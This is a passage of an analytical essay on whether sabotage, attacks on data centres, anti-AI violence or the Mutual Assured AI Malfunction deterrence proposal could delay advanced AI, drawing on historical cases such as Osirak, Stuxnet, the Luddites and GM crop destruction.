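Scher and colleagues want the ban in MIRI's proposed treaty to last only until researchers can build superintelligence safely. Even a ban of ten or twenty years would delay AI for longer than a depression or a war over Taiwan probably would. Limits on chips make such a delay technically plausible as long as frontier training needs tens of thousands of them.

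OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a developer can stop its largest runs for weeks and survive, which some people in the industry had doubted. Both stopped for their own reasons and continued smaller projects. No company has permanently abandoned a model because of the danger of autonomous AI, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to any limit on training. A lasting stop would require governments to take steps they have only begun to discuss.

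## What has sabotage achieved in practice?

Past sabotage of nuclear programmes, ordinary data centres, textile machines and fields of experimental crops mostly caused delays of months or a few years. No publicly known attack has destroyed a site where a company was training a frontier model. Saboteurs can only frighten people or damage what they work with, and the victims usually start repairing the damage the next day. A government that bans a technology can also fine or imprison people who carry on with it.

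### Iraq after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor had not yet started running. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, one of the two materials used in nuclear bombs. France never supplied a replacement, so Iraq lost that route to a bomb.

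*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a history based on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no real weapons programme before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Afterwards Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium, which was slower and technically harder than the plutonium route, and the effort grew. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff rose from 400 to 7,000, but he is a disputed witness and the exact figures may be wrong. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, even though it had run the programme badly. Defeat in the Gulf War and the United Nations inspections that followed ended the programme.

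Historians disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Defenders of the attack argue that Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which would mean the attack delayed the program by most of a decade. Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed any attempt. If the critics are right, the attack gained no time and gave Iraq a reason to try harder to build a bomb.

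Some simple arithmetic shows how an attack can backfire. Suppose a programme has W years of work left, an attack destroys S years' worth, and the target then works r times as fast as before. The attack changes the finishing date by

delay = (W + S) / r − W

The target's response to sabotage can matter more than the damage. If a hypothetical programme had six years of work left and sabotage destroyed four years of completed work, it would finish four years late at its old pace. If the target doubled that pace after the attack, the programme would finish a year early.

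Iraq could speed up because it hadn't been trying very hard. AI companies are already borrowing to build as fast as they can, so doubling their pace after an attack would be much harder. But a government could speed up the work by paying for data centres or giving one company everybody's chips.

Targets don't always respond as Iraq did. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria apparently never tried to build another. But the attack may not be the main reason, because Syria had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011.

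### What Stuxnet cost Iran

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the type of uranium that bombs need. In 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Reporters have traced the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged involvement. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

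Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's uranium enrichment range from almost no time to two years. International inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in mid-2009, 3,800 in early 2010 and 4,800 that November, so by this measure Iran lost nearly a year and a half of growth. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials privately estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. In 2013, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that Stuxnet had hardly delayed Iran, because the plant produced more enriched uranium while it had fewer working centrifuges.

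These estimates conflict because they measure different things. A plant can lose machines and still produce more if the remaining ones run better. Nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without Stuxnet. An attack on AI would be just as hard to assess. If a company lost a tenth of its chips but found a better training method the same month, outsiders might see no effect on its models.

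Iran replaced the broken machines, and its programme later became much larger. When saboteurs struck Natanz again in April 2021, Iran responded within days by enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. Another cause was the United States' decision three years earlier to abandon its nuclear agreement with Iran. That agreement, reached in 2015, had taken about 13,000 centrifuges out of use, about thirteen times as many as Stuxnet did. Iran kept to its main limits until 2019, so the agreement also kept machines out of use for longer.

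Officials also disagreed about how long bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear program. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at up to two years. Inspectors couldn't settle the question because they could no longer check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%.

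### The data-centre strikes of 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. By the autumn, Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's data centres.

An attack on a data centre can stop its services until the computers are running again, and can permanently destroy any data that nobody has copied elsewhere. The owner also loses AI capability if it can't replace destroyed chips that it needs to train and run models.

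| Attack | Services | Data | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon, from March 1 | Banking, payments and taxis failed; some sites were still down in September | Amazon lost everything stored only in Bahrain or in one part of its Emirati network | No known loss at the frontier |
| Russia on Kyiv, from September 23 | About 100,000 households had internet problems | Unknown | No known loss |
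| Ukraine on Russian companies, October 8–18 | Payments, email and taxis failed across Russia | The companies have disclosed little | Possibly much of what Yandex used for training |

In the Gulf, drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another strike damaged a third site in Bahrain. Several large banks and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Amazon had prepared for failures by dividing each region into zones that back one another up. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing at least two would be

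3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

That protects well against fires and power cuts, but an attacker can hit several zones on the same morning, and the Emirates lost two of its three zones.

Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. In September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. After the first strike, Amazon had begun advising customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the region failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A few weeks' warning therefore saved most of them from a permanent loss. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not act on the warning because the law forbade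 them to keep data abroad.

Analysts disagree about what Iran wanted. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati data centres deliberately, perhaps to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. It doubts that Iran knew whether the sites were used for military work. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) cites researchers who note that American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on its bases. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, so the data centres may just have been convenient targets.

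No frontier developer has announced that it lost a training run in these strikes. The strikes may have more effect on where companies build next. The Emirates are revising plans for a very large AI campus and considering spreading it over several sites and putting parts underground. Insurance in the region has also become more expensive.

The war may not be over. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Later that month, The New York Times reported that the American and Israeli militaries had plans for new strikes on Iran after the November elections.

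### How one company in Kyiv kept most of its customers online

On September 23 a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre that housed the equipment of the web-hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in twenty had problems, because MiroHost had set aside computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The company's founder also said that 90 to 95% of customers used equipment outside Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. If so, 5 to 10% still depended on Kyiv, and at least half of those had problems. MiroHost therefore protected most of its customers by moving them before the attack, and rescued few or none afterwards. This was expensive, since the company had roughly doubled its computing capacity, and many other Ukrainian providers can't afford to do the same.

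AI developers could adopt part of MiroHost's approach by keeping copies of their model weights in several countries. Backup computing power would be harder to arrange. A second Project Rainier would cost many billions of dollars, and Anthropic would be unlikely to leave it idle as a backup. Many small sites can't replace the large clusters that train advanced models (Mint, 2026).

### Yandex's supercomputers

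Ukraine retaliated on October 8, 9 and 11 with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. Its drones then hit a site owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one that served the social network VKontakte. Taxi orders, payments and Yandex's AI chatbots failed, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three within four days. Russia also requires companies to store their data inside the country, so Yandex couldn't rely on foreign sites as MiroHost had.

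This is the clearest case so far of an attack on hardware for training AI. The three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, two of them in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. The supercomputers run on Nvidia's A100 chips and had about 3,800 of them in total when they entered an international ranking in 2021. Those chips could do roughly the work of 1,200 newer H100s, which would cost less than $40 million at 2025 prices. Rainier has hundreds of times as much computing power as those chips combined.

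Yandex could easily afford that, but American export controls bar Nvidia from selling the chips to Russia. Most of the other equipment in a Russian data centre is foreign too. In an interview relayed by Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, the security researcher Oleg Shakirov says that sanctions and high world demand both make replacements hard to find. He adds that nobody really knows how bad the damage is. Most experts expect repairs to take months or years, far longer than an American company would probably need to replace 3,800 old chips.

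Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, says the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have minimal effect on the global race. Both may be right, since one estimate already put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China. Some of Yandex's AI work survived the strikes, because the company published the weights of one of its smaller language models in 2025 and copies exist well beyond Russia.

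Some reports exaggerated the effects. The network company Cloudflare found that traffic from automated social media accounts had only moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had suggested that the strikes reduced this traffic. The Sberbank site was still under construction, and the bank said the attack had not affected its services.

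Russia may have lost more than it gained by starting these attacks on data centres. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, who thinks Russian data centres are more vulnerable than Ukrainian ones. A Russian pro-war blogger complained that both countries had informally treated data centres as off limits until Russia struck first.

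### Broken looms and trampled crops

Private saboteurs have fewer resources than states, and they often attack a technology that is already spreading. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines between 1811 and 1816 because they blamed employers' use of machinery for low wages and lost jobs. In the first year they destroyed about 1,000 knitting frames around Nottingham, out of more than 20,000 in the region. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent some 12,000 troops. After trials in York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men.

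A few employers raised wages for a time, but the machines kept spreading. In Yorkshire the Luddites attacked powered shears, which did the work of skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth. The historian E. P. Thompson quotes figures showing that the number of these shears rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. The attacks probably delayed mechanisation by only a few years in a few towns, if at all.

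Historians disagree about what the Luddites were trying to achieve. Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". If he was right, wages are a fairer test of its success than the number of machines. Thompson thought some Luddites also hoped for a revolution.

English farm workers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was so cheap that many farmers had gained little from them, and some were not sorry to lose them. The cloth makers had strong reasons to replace their shears, and AI companies would have strong reasons to rebuild their data centres, because they expect to earn a lot from them.

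Sabotage by opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had a more lasting effect, at least in Europe. The biologist Marcel Kuntz counted about 80 attacks on trials run by universities and public institutes, mainly in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. An attack could destroy a growing season's work, or much more. In 2010 activists in Colmar, in eastern France, destroyed 70 vines that scientists had been studying for years to find a way to resist a plant virus.

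Some researchers gave up, and others hired guards. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found that for every euro spent on research in Swiss GM field trials, another 78 cents went on security. Applications for GM field trials in the European Union fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001.

The saboteurs were not solely responsible for that. European governments approved no new GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004, and many supermarkets refused to sell the food. When the chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States in 2012, it blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. It is still unclear how much the destruction added to this opposition. Europe lost much of the industry, but farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, on about 190 million hectares by 2019.

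### Violence over AI in 2026

Two attacks in the United States in April 2026 were clearly connected to AI. On April 6 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days earlier.

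On April 10 a 20-year-old man allegedly set fire to the gate of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. He carried a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies. He has pleaded not guilty. Nobody died in either attack, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no link between them and no organised campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

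Neither attack seems to have delayed AI. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than five months after the attack on Altman's home, and the pauses in its work that summer followed its own security failures.

Threats are much more common than attacks. Police in dozens of American towns answered more than 100 calls about threats over data centres within a year, according to a CNN investigation cited in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. Very few of the threats led to violence. Other people have vandalised machines in anger, and Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) mentions graffiti-covered robots and burned-out Waymo driverless cars.

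It is hard to tell whether the threats influence decisions. In Michigan, the treasurer of Saline Township resigned in May because of threats over a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. But Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that officials have received threats whichever way they voted. The council in Marshall, Michigan, had already voted for a one-year moratorium when police warned its members of a death threat. In Salix, Iowa, the council rejected a moratorium after receiving threats.

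Lawful opponents have achieved far more than saboteurs. By August more than 500 local restrictions on data centres were in force across the United States, and the Saline project alone led at least 19 Michigan municipalities to declare moratoriums. Violence could make lawful opposition harder. Several towns have moved, cancelled or restricted public meetings because of threats. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) cites reports that police have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security.

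Abrams also mentions the Volcano Group, whose sabotage in March 2024 stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for about a week. Four months later, the state government approved the first stage of the factory's expansion, which many local residents had opposed peacefully.

### Does terrorism achieve its political aims?

The political scientist Max Abrahms tested this in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He studied 28 groups that the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations and identified 42 policy goals that they had announced, of which they had achieved 7%. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worse than those that mainly attacked soldiers. Abrahms thinks people who see attacks on civilians conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, and so refuse even small concessions.

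Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the research organisation RAND reached a similar result in 2008. They studied how terrorist groups had ended since 1968, leaving out those that split up and carried on under other names. Of the rest, only 10% had won, while 43% had stopped because they joined the political process and 40% because police or intelligence services had caught or killed their main members.

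The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Robert Pape, who found that target governments made significant concessions in six of 11 suicide campaigns that ended between 1980 and 2001. Abrahms objects that these campaigns targeted only a few countries, mainly Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey. Most of the campaigns also tried to make a government withdraw its army from a territory, which it can do without giving up anything its own citizens depend on.

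None of these studies covers a campaign to stop a technology, but the closest individual case fits the pattern. Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in an attempt to turn people against industrial society. Newspapers published his manifesto, but personal computers and the internet spread across America during those years, and he went to prison for life.

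### What makes the damage last

Equipment is easy to replace if somebody still makes it and is willing to sell it. If factories add as many AI chips each year as the world already has, as in the earlier example, they could replace a tenth of all existing chips in about five weeks. An owner whose chips were destroyed would take longer to recover, because it would have to compete with other buyers for new ones. Yandex is worse off because it has no legal way to buy American chips. Saboteurs could hold back the whole field for years only by destroying chips about as fast as factories made them, which would amount to a war.

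Waldinger compared the effects of bombing German universities with the effects of dismissing their scientists, and showed that skilled people are harder to replace than buildings. Yet killing scientists has a poor record of stopping programmes. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran's parliament voted to enrich more uranium and restrict inspections within a week of the assassination of another leading scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020.

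Germany's own government had driven the scientists out of its universities. AI companies and their governments would try hard to replace anyone they lost.

Political reaction explains most of the difference between Iraq and European farming. Saddam Hussein's government wanted the technology more after the attack. In Europe, saboteurs attacked GM crops, which voters and supermarkets already disliked, so governments had little reason to rescue them. Public opinion on data centres looks more like the European case. In a CNN poll in September, almost nine in ten Americans said they were more worried than excited about the growing number of data centres. But the Trump administration strongly supports the industry and treats it as part of a contest with China, which makes a response like Iraq's more likely if a foreign state attacked. Even if public opposition prevailed in the US, the history of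 GM crops suggests that much of the work would move to countries that still wanted it.

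## Could the threat of sabotage between states hold AI below the autonomous level?

A government might decide not to start a highly advanced AI project if it expects its rivals to wreck it. Threats could hold AI back in this way even though most attacks have only delayed their targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a strategy based on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

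### Why a state would attack a rival's project

If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way to block nuclear retaliation. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. Its rivals would therefore want to stop the project whether or not they expected the state to keep control. Promises wouldn't reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

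Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The United States and China may be only months apart today, but a lead of a few months could become overwhelming during a recursion.

Under MAIM, rivals would respond to such a project in escalating steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

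Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, because powerful states have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher prefer a treaty but agree that MAIM may already be the default. They add that the threat alone could lead countries to police their own developers. The claim that MAIM is the default remains largely untested, since no publicly known attack has destroyed a frontier training site. States may be attacking in secret, or may not yet think that superintelligence is close.

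The proposal also includes measures to make the standoff less dangerous. States would tell one another which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals verify what their chips were doing. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects, because rivals might think they were preparing to seek dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja want all this to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Even that delay requires rivals to share an idea of what is forbidden, notice violations, be able to damage the offending project, and convince its owner that they would.

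### A line that researchers cross gradually

Hendrycks has suggested forbidding a fleet of thousands of AIs that do fully automated AI research. A developer could assemble such a fleet only if its models could already work for long periods without supervision, which is the weakest sense of autonomy. MAIM could therefore work as intended, stopping the later step to superintelligence, and still let AI reach the autonomous level in that sense.

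There may also be no clear moment when research becomes automatic. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. In 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI completed a growing share of research tasks on their own, but it is hard to say when this should have alarmed the Chinese government.

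David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) applies a checklist from deterrence theory to the proposal and finds that its main weakness is the lack of a workable line. A developer that trains a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research, even without intending to. The developer can't reliably predict what the model will be able to do, and can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A line that covered all this would forbid much of the industry's ordinary work.

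Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "devastating", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout would be obvious to everybody, unlike a modest improvement in a model's ability to do research.

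Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, although such an early line would also delay some of AI's benefits. Only a version of MAIM with a line this early could plausibly keep AI below the autonomous level.

### Seeing the project

Foreign governments can count chips and photograph data centres. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that they may still be unable to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data also drive progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed far less hardware than their American competitors.

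Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many developers at once, some with several sites. A government that feared sabotage could spread false reports that its project was behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to help, since a state could threaten to attack unless a rival allows inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state can't threaten a forbidden project without knowing that it exists, and it may need the inspections to find out. It could threaten something else instead, but that would be blackmail against a country that might have done nothing wrong.

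Mistakes in the other direction could start a war. Suppose a rival is running a forbidden project in 5% of periods. Analysts notice it half the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the periods when there is no such project. The chance that a given alarm is real is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 21%

Four out of five alarms would be false. The numbers are invented, but any state watching for a rare event would get mostly false alarms unless those were very rare too. Arnold's example of a false alarm is China buying chips for ordinary cloud computing and Washington mistaking the purchase for a race to superintelligence.

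### Damaging the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are very vulnerable to sabotage. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Their security is lax, and a powerful state could block their supply of new hardware for months or years.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the proposal in an early commentary. Mazarr restates their objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This seems right for an attack meant to stop all AI work. An attacker that wanted only to interrupt the largest training runs would need to hit far fewer targets, because few sites are big enough for them.

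Interrupting a training run is also much easier than ending a project, because developers can restart the run elsewhere from a saved copy. Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in training across several sites to make projects still harder to stop. MIRI doubts that a mere delay would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world.

### How often would a secret project escape?

Suppose a forbidden project takes four periods, perhaps of three months each. In each period a rival has a 50% chance of detecting it and, if it does, a 50% chance of stopping it. The project then has a 25% chance of being stopped in each period, and the chance that it escapes is

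(1 − 0.5 × 0.5)^4 = 0.75^4 = 32%

The result depends heavily on where the project is and on whether the rival's failures are related:

| Situation | Chance of detection per period | Chance of then stopping it | Project escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| Hidden site | 20% | 50% | 66% |
| Hidden, hardened sites | 20% | 20% | 85% |
| Monitoring either always works or never does | 100% or 0%, equally likely | 50% | 53% |
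| Monitoring and attacks each always work or never do | 100% or 0%, equally likely | 100% or 0%, equally likely | 75% |

In the last two rows, the rival is no worse on average than in the starting case, but the project escapes more often because the rival's failures repeat. For example, if analysts look for enormous data centres and the project depends on a new algorithm that needs only a modest one, they will probably miss it in the fourth period for the same reason as in the first.

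Extra time helps the rival only if its failures in different periods are unrelated. Over twelve periods, the chance of escape falls to 3% in the starting case, but stays at 50% if monitoring either always works or never does. A second rival with the same abilities, such as Russia, would cut the chance of escape over four periods from 32% to 10%, but only if the two rivals failed for different reasons.

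A fast project gives rivals fewer chances to sabotage it. Abecassis thinks a recursion could plausibly finish before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. A recursion that took a single period would escape sabotage 75% of the time, even in the starting case.

Spreading a project over several sites makes it easier to detect but can make it harder to stop. If each of ten sites has a 10% chance of discovery, there is a 65% chance that somebody finds at least one. But a rival that knows about one site can't necessarily stop the work at the other nine.

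### Believing the threat

An attack on a data centre could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and American leaders might guess this and ignore the threat of sabotage.

Most governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. The RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as officials understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

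In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25% chance of slowing AI by at least six months, assuming that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. He gets this figure by multiplying a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

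He counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so his estimates imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25% is better read as the chance that China's pressure makes the United States back down. All three inputs are one person's judgement.

### Does the standoff have a stable outcome?

Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Nuclear deterrence is close to one, because a state that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

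V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is what the attacker loses just by trying. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike that works nine times in ten, and 910 to justify one that works one time in ten. Weapons that can survive an attack lower π, which makes it safe for both sides to wait.

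The same paper argues that this safety disappears in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The follower has no effective way to retaliate if the leader succeeds and keeps control, and suffers the full damage too if the leader loses control. Waiting can be disastrous in either case, so each side is tempted to move first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons of this kind because, under MAIM, rivals would attack a project before it was finished rather than retaliate afterward. That answers part of the objection, but the formula can also describe a state deciding whether to race under MAIM. Let π be the chance that its project escapes sabotage, I what it spends, and D any harm it suffers beyond losing the project. The RAND researchers argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project rivals destroy.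 If so, D is close to zero and V* is I/π. With a 32% chance of escape, racing is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than about three times the money spent. A government that thought superintelligence would bring lasting dominance would readily accept those odds.

Rivals would have to threaten more than the project itself to deter it. If the prize were worth ten times the spending, they would have to threaten further harm worth about three times the spending if the project had a 32% chance of escaping sabotage, and 26 times if it had a 75% chance. Better hiding places therefore push rivals towards threatening a wider war. Deterrence could be easier if leaders valued the prize less because they feared losing control of a superintelligence, or if they were cautious and might not gamble a huge investment even at favourable odds.

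Each side may also strike first because it fears being attacked for seeming close to superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government that publicly commits itself to preventive attacks also has to prepare them, and its rival would see the preparations.

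The leading state could try to reassure its rivals instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it won't use it to override a rival's sovereignty. The rival sees the signal, and then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. In a simple version, the rival attacks if

(1 − r) × X > W

where r is its confidence that the leader will show restraint, X what it would lose if the leader didn't, and W the cost of war. If war costs a fifth as much as losing its sovereignty, it must be at least 80% confident to stay at peace. That is a great deal of trust to ask for. Delaney suggests training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that any promise could bind a country that nobody could resist any longer.

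### A lasting halt or a race in hardened sites

MAIM could lead to a lasting halt if states used their threats to obtain inspections and then relied on those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore see deterrence as a path to enforceable agreements. Rivals would have little reason to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides instead of speeding them up as a race does.

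Without inspections, a halt probably wouldn't last. If one state attempted a secret project every ten years, and each attempt had the 32% chance of escape from the starting case, the halt would have only a 15% chance of surviving five attempts. If inspectors reduced the chance of escape to 10%, the halt's chance of surviving five attempts would rise to 59%.

States could also keep racing while protecting their projects as best they can. Abecassis has seen this happen in tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI covertly, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in them. Players don't suffer the consequences of a real war, so this is only weak evidence that mutual sabotage could be stable without stopping AI.

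The delay might be small. If sabotage halved the yearly growth factor of training compute, from 4.1x to about 2x, and methods kept improving 3x a year, three years of normal progress would take

3 × ln(4.1 × 3) / ln(2.05 × 3) = 4.1 years

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A determined state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to manage a race, but making it means giving up the claim that threats would hold AI below any particular level.

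Some American strategists favour protecting AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would be pointless. Mazarr combines this resilience with a mutual promise not to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so neither side would at any point have total dominance or a good reason for war. If governments follow this advice, the threat of sabotage will restrain AI less, and development will continue.

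Protecting AI projects from sabotage may not remove the danger of war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A frightened rival would then have to choose between accepting a project and starting an open war.

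## How likely is an interruption before AI becomes autonomous?

Many published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive assume that nothing interrupts the research. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 it told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that, on that assumption, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of reaching this level by 2047. The forecasts in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* depend on the same assumption.

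The dates therefore leave out most of what the earlier sections describe. A world war or a severe pandemic would surely count as a major disruption, and a long depression probably would too. To get an overall forecast, a reader has to put the risk back in:

chance of AI by a date = chance if nothing interrupts × (1 − chance of an interruption that delays it past that date)

Someone who accepts 50% by 2047, and sees a 30% chance of such an interruption, should say 35%.

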